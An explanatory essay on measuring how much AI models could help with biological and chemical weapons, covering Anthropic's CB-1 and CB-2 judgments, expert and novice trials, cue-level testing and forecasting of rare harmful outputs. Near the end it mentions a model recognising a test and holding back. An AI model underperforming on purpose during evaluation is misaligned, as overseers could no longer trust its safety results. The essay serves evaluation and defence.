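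Anthropic treats its strongest recent models as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution, because it finds it hard to determine whether they have. It has become less sure over time that its models fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold for new weapons. In September, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses.

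Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that anyone can use it. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The two thresholds concern users who would ask different questions. Someone with a basic science degree may not know what to ask, while a well-funded team may ask better questions than the testers did.

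### Who supplies the connection

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 took several forms. The last row of the table describes an independent trial of older models.

| Kind of test | What happens | Who supplies the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers multiple-choice questions about viruses, with images | The expert who wrote the question |
| Long task | The model works through many steps towards a goal | The tester sets the goal, and the model connects the steps |
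| Design from data | The model studies measurements of biological sequences and designs better ones | The tester chooses the data and the goal, and the model looks for the pattern |
| Expert-led session | A specialist develops a harmful scenario with the model and rates its help | Largely the specialist, through the questions |
| Team exercise | Biologists work on a set problem with people skilled at using language models | The organisers set the problem, and the team and the model do the rest |
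| Trial with novices | Beginners attempt laboratory tasks with or without a model | The researchers set the objective, and the beginner has to find the questions |

The question set provides the strongest cue because its multiple-choice options include the right answer. This puts it close to cue level 5, where the question states the conclusion. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts who had taken the test averaged 0.221. That is a strong result, but a user at home would have to ask without answer options or a question written by a virologist.

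The long tasks leave more to the model. Two of them covered the design of a complex process from start to finish, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The model had to work out the intermediate questions itself, but people had already decided which goal was worth pursuing.

In the design test, Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment the testers did not identify. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as highly as possible. Dyno Therapeutics had given the same challenge to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, the model did better than three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person. The data were unpublished, so the model couldn't have recalled the answers.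 This is good evidence that it can find a pattern nobody has described to it in data that somebody has chosen for it.

### What the experts had to contribute

In the expert-led sessions, specialists rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

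Anthropic also asked its STEM fellows to attempt the same kind of design work. The model contributed a good deal and helped them sort good options from bad, but the fellows needed their knowledge of the subject to ask questions that drew out useful information. According to Anthropic, the model extends whatever framing the user gives it, "such that weak questions produce weak answers". Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes forward.

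Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new, which bears directly on whether models volunteer connections. It tended to return to the same design however people prompted it, as earlier models kept returning to the same few research ideas. Specialists and generalists both reported that it did not give them ideas they didn't already have.

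Those reports are some of the closest evidence available on whether models volunteer ideas in a dangerous field, but specialists could report only the ideas they recognised as valuable. Most participants also used an earlier version of the model, trained to refuse much less. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, though it observed similar ones in the finished model.

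The team exercise tested whether a model could make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and a language-model expert, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' advantage lay in details such as a conflict between several resistance genes, which the model hadn't pointed out. So the model helped generalists with the assigned problem, but it took a specialist to notice one that wasn't in the assignment.

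### Would such tests catch a sudden improvement?

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. He quotes Anthropic's account of a larger team exercise, with one problem about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. On the two problems, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

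Mowshowitz called these results "a modest improvement all around". He worries about the day when somebody finds a way round the models' characteristic failures and the improvement is no longer modest. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

Such a change could come from a new model or from a new way of using an old one. Repeating the exercise with each release has a fair chance of detecting a better model, but it is much less likely to detect a better method, because the participants use the methods they know. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5.1 offers some reassurance, but only about methods already tried. Better prompts and software reduced the model's failures somewhat, but it was still short of new ideas despite sustained effort by the testers.

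### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence about people who may not know what to ask comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled the work of producing a harmless virus, one that doctors use in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models.

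Four people with access to models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks in the sequence, compared with five people without access (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without models. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight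 hindrance and a doubling of success.

Each participant received an objective but no instructions, so they had to work out what to ask. They also had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. In most biology benchmarks, by contrast, experts write the questions, using technical terms that a beginner may never have met. Hong and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why models do so well on benchmarks but helped so little in the laboratory. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

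Some of the results fit that explanation. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40 percent never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although all participants had received four hours of training in using language models. But poor questions can't explain all of the results. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved assembling DNA, and much laboratory work depends on manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

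A third group, equally inexperienced and using the same models, could separate these causes if it also had a list of questions written by a biologist. If its members did much better than the beginners who had to write their own, the beginners' questions were the obstacle. If they did no better, the obstacle was probably the models' answers or the participants' lab skills.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still good evidence that a high benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

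### Which way the error runs

A test that supplies the question can overstate or understate how much a model helps, depending on who will use it. It overstates the help to a novice who would never have asked that question. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of an expert's questions correctly, but a beginner would think of only one in ten of them. If those questions are as hard as the rest, the beginner gets correct answers to 9 percent of the expert's questions, and may not be able to tell which of the answers they receive are wrong.

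The tests can also underestimate what an expert could get from the model. If weak questions produce weak answers, a specialist who knows of an unusual method or an unpublished result may get more from the model than any tester did. Five biologists working for 16 hours each put in 80 hours in total, which a team of ten would exceed on its second day. Skilled users are already a practical concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

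Question sets also tend to understate what a model can do when it works as an agent and sets its own subquestions. A question set records one answer to one question, but an agent can divide a vague goal into a hundred specific questions, answer them and follow up the best. Anthropic's long tasks allow some of this, within limits on time and computing. In the ordinary version of the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours for running tools and a million tokens. It improved on every measure in another version, where it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports on earlier attempts by an older model. The ordinary score was therefore not the best the model could do, though the reports may have helped more than the extra time did.

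A test can also miss a connection that its author doesn't know. The author has to decide in advance which answers are right, so a model that found a new valid approach might lose marks for it. Anthropic, for example, has an automated test of whether models can design DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening. It acknowledges that the scoring may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work, and it plans to retire the test.

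The RNA test partly avoids this problem because it scores a design by how well the sequence performs, not by how closely it resembles an expected answer. A design that no person has thought of can therefore score well. Human graders can also recognise an unexpected idea, though they might dismiss one outside their field.

These errors bear on different thresholds, so they don't cancel out. For CB-1, the main danger is overstating what people with basic training could do, which would lead a developer to add safeguards it may not need. For CB-2, the relevant users are well-funded teams with capable agents and plenty of time, so any error is more likely to give false reassurance.

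### The same links at five cue levels

Testers could measure how much a question contributes by asking about the same connections at every cue level. New uses for existing drugs would be a harmless subject for such a test. The figures in the following example are invented.

Researchers collect 100 links between an approved drug and a new use, all first published after the model's training text ends. In one, a hay-fever tablet relieves night cramps. They also make up 100 decoys, which are plausible pairs of a drug and a disease where the drug does nothing. For each pair, they write five questions and count how often the model proposes or accepts the drug as a treatment.

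| Cue level | Question | Real links | Decoys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrelated task | "Write a packing list for a week's hiking." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. General topic | "Write an overview of treatments for night cramps." | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Both fields named | "Does this hay-fever tablet have any bearing on night cramps?" | 41 | 12 | 29 |
| 4. Link hinted | "The tablet calms a nerve signal that is overactive in night cramps. What might that suggest?" | 68 | 25 | 43 |
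| 5. Conclusion stated | "Could the tablet relieve night cramps, yes or no?" | 92 | 60 | 32 |

At level 5, the model accepted 92 percent of the real links but also 60 of the 100 decoys, so much of its score comes from a tendency to say yes. A developer who reported only the real links would overstate what the model knew. After subtracting the decoy acceptance rate, the model does best at level 4, where it gets a hint but still has to reach the conclusion.

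The last column rises most between levels 2 and 3, when the question first names the tablet. A patient who asks for an overview would learn of three of the 100 new treatments, while a researcher who already suspects the right drug would get a positive answer for 41. Neither figure correctly measures the model's ability unless we also specify who is asking.

An agent given only the patient's request, "find a new treatment for night cramps", could ask the researcher's level 3 question about each of 2,000 approved drugs. It would then find the right drug 41 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. But if it accepted wrong drugs as often as it accepted the decoys, it would also produce about 240 false leads. The decoys were deliberately plausible, so the real number would probably be lower, but somebody would still have to check a long list. How much the level 2 score understates what the agent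 can do therefore depends on how easily it can test its candidates.

### How often a rare remark turns up

The model left 97 of the 100 new uses out of its overviews, but each request was only one attempt. A link that is missing from one answer may appear in another, and a widely used model gives an enormous number of answers. If a particular link appears with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* conversations is

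*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the model mentions the hay-fever tablet in one out of every 10,000 conversations about night cramps, so *p* = 0.0001. If only 5 percent of readers would recognise that the remark mattered, the chance that the model mentions the tablet in a given conversation and the reader recognises that it matters is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 0.000005.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one mention | Chance that a reader recognises one |
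|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 99% |

A tester who read 100 conversations would have a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing, although the link would almost certainly appear somewhere among 100,000. We can reasonably say that the model volunteers this connection, but so rarely that nobody may benefit. Because the prompt doesn't indicate that the remark is important, the reader has to recognise this and then act on it. If one in ten of the readers who recognised the link followed it up, the chance that anyone benefited in 100,000 conversations would fall from 39 to about 5 percent.

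If 1,000 test conversations contain no mention, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003, because at that rate about one test in twenty would contain no mention by chance. That is 30 times the rate in the example and would produce about 300 mentions in 100,000 conversations.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt was to produce the behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. One way to estimate this likelihood, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, is to have the model answer the same prompt many times. Two prompts that both fail to produce the behaviour on the first attempt may have very different probabilities, and the higher one is a sign that a larger set of prompts might contain some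 that succeed.

If prompt *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that *n* prompts with one answer each produce the behaviour at least once is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This reduces to the simpler formula when all the probabilities are equal. In practice they vary widely, and much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest values. A small test is unlikely to include those prompts, so the researchers forecast how high the values would go. They converted each probability to a score,

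*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

took the ten highest scores in the test, and fitted a straight line to the relationship between a score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts so rare that the test contained none of them.

Suppose the strongest of 100 test prompts elicits a behaviour with probability 0.0003, and the strongest of 1,000 elicits it with probability 0.018. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 8 and 4, so the value halved when the number of prompts rose tenfold. If it keeps halving, it will be 2 for the strongest of 10,000 prompts and 1 for the strongest of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 14 and 37 percent. A behaviour that hardly ever appeared in the test would then appear in more than a third of the answers to the strongest prompt in a deployment of that size.

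The researchers tried this on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for the strongest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all their settings. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Theirs were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one appearance, they were off by an average factor of about 20.

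They also found that the overall chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed, as with the hay-fever tablet. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. This method takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other ways. In a smaller experiment, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key word anywhere in the text. The forecasts remained accurate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to count unprompted remarks, which could also appear anywhere in an answer.

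The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, whereas large services receive billions. They also assume that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker who studies the model and adapts, or an expert who asks something no tester had considered, would break that assumption.

The method is also limited for unstated inferences, because testers can calculate an elicitation probability only for behaviour they can define precisely enough for a program to recognise. They could do this for the hay-fever tablet, since they know the link and can search the answers for the tablet's name, but not for a connection that nobody has made. The forecast would therefore measure how often a model volunteers known connections, and testers would have to assume that it volunteers unknown ones at a similar rate.

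### Why developers still use prompted tests

One advantage of fixed questions is that testers can repeat them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, written by experts with doctorates, that the organisation now runs regularly on models from ten developers. The prompts measure whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, not how capable the models are. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37 to 57 percent. SecureBio could see the change because the questions had stayed the same. Conversations with experts vary too much to show such a change as clearly.

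Small score differences aren't meaningful even when a test is repeated. On the older version of Anthropic's virology question set, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test software, their scores were 0.55 and 0.59, so the order reversed without any change in the models.

Question sets also take less time and labor than trials with human participants. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 23,000 hours in all. Two newer models came out during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A developer can run a question set on several versions of a model before release and on every later version.

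Prompted tests also give a cautious estimate of risk, at least for novices. If a model can't complete a connection after an expert has named both halves, it is unlikely to volunteer that connection to a beginner. A low score is therefore informative, provided that the testers have tried seriously to elicit the ability and the model hasn't recognised the test and held back. In the invented drug figures, if the model had scored no better on real links than on decoys at level 4, there would have been little reason to worry about level 2.

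This advantage disappears once models pass. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions and exceeded the notable level on both long tasks, so these results can no longer rule out much. Anthropic now says its automated tests are necessary but not sufficient for judging a model of this class. It relies heavily on sessions with experts and other people to decide about CB-2. Those sessions cost far more and are harder to repeat, and their results depend on what the participants think to ask.
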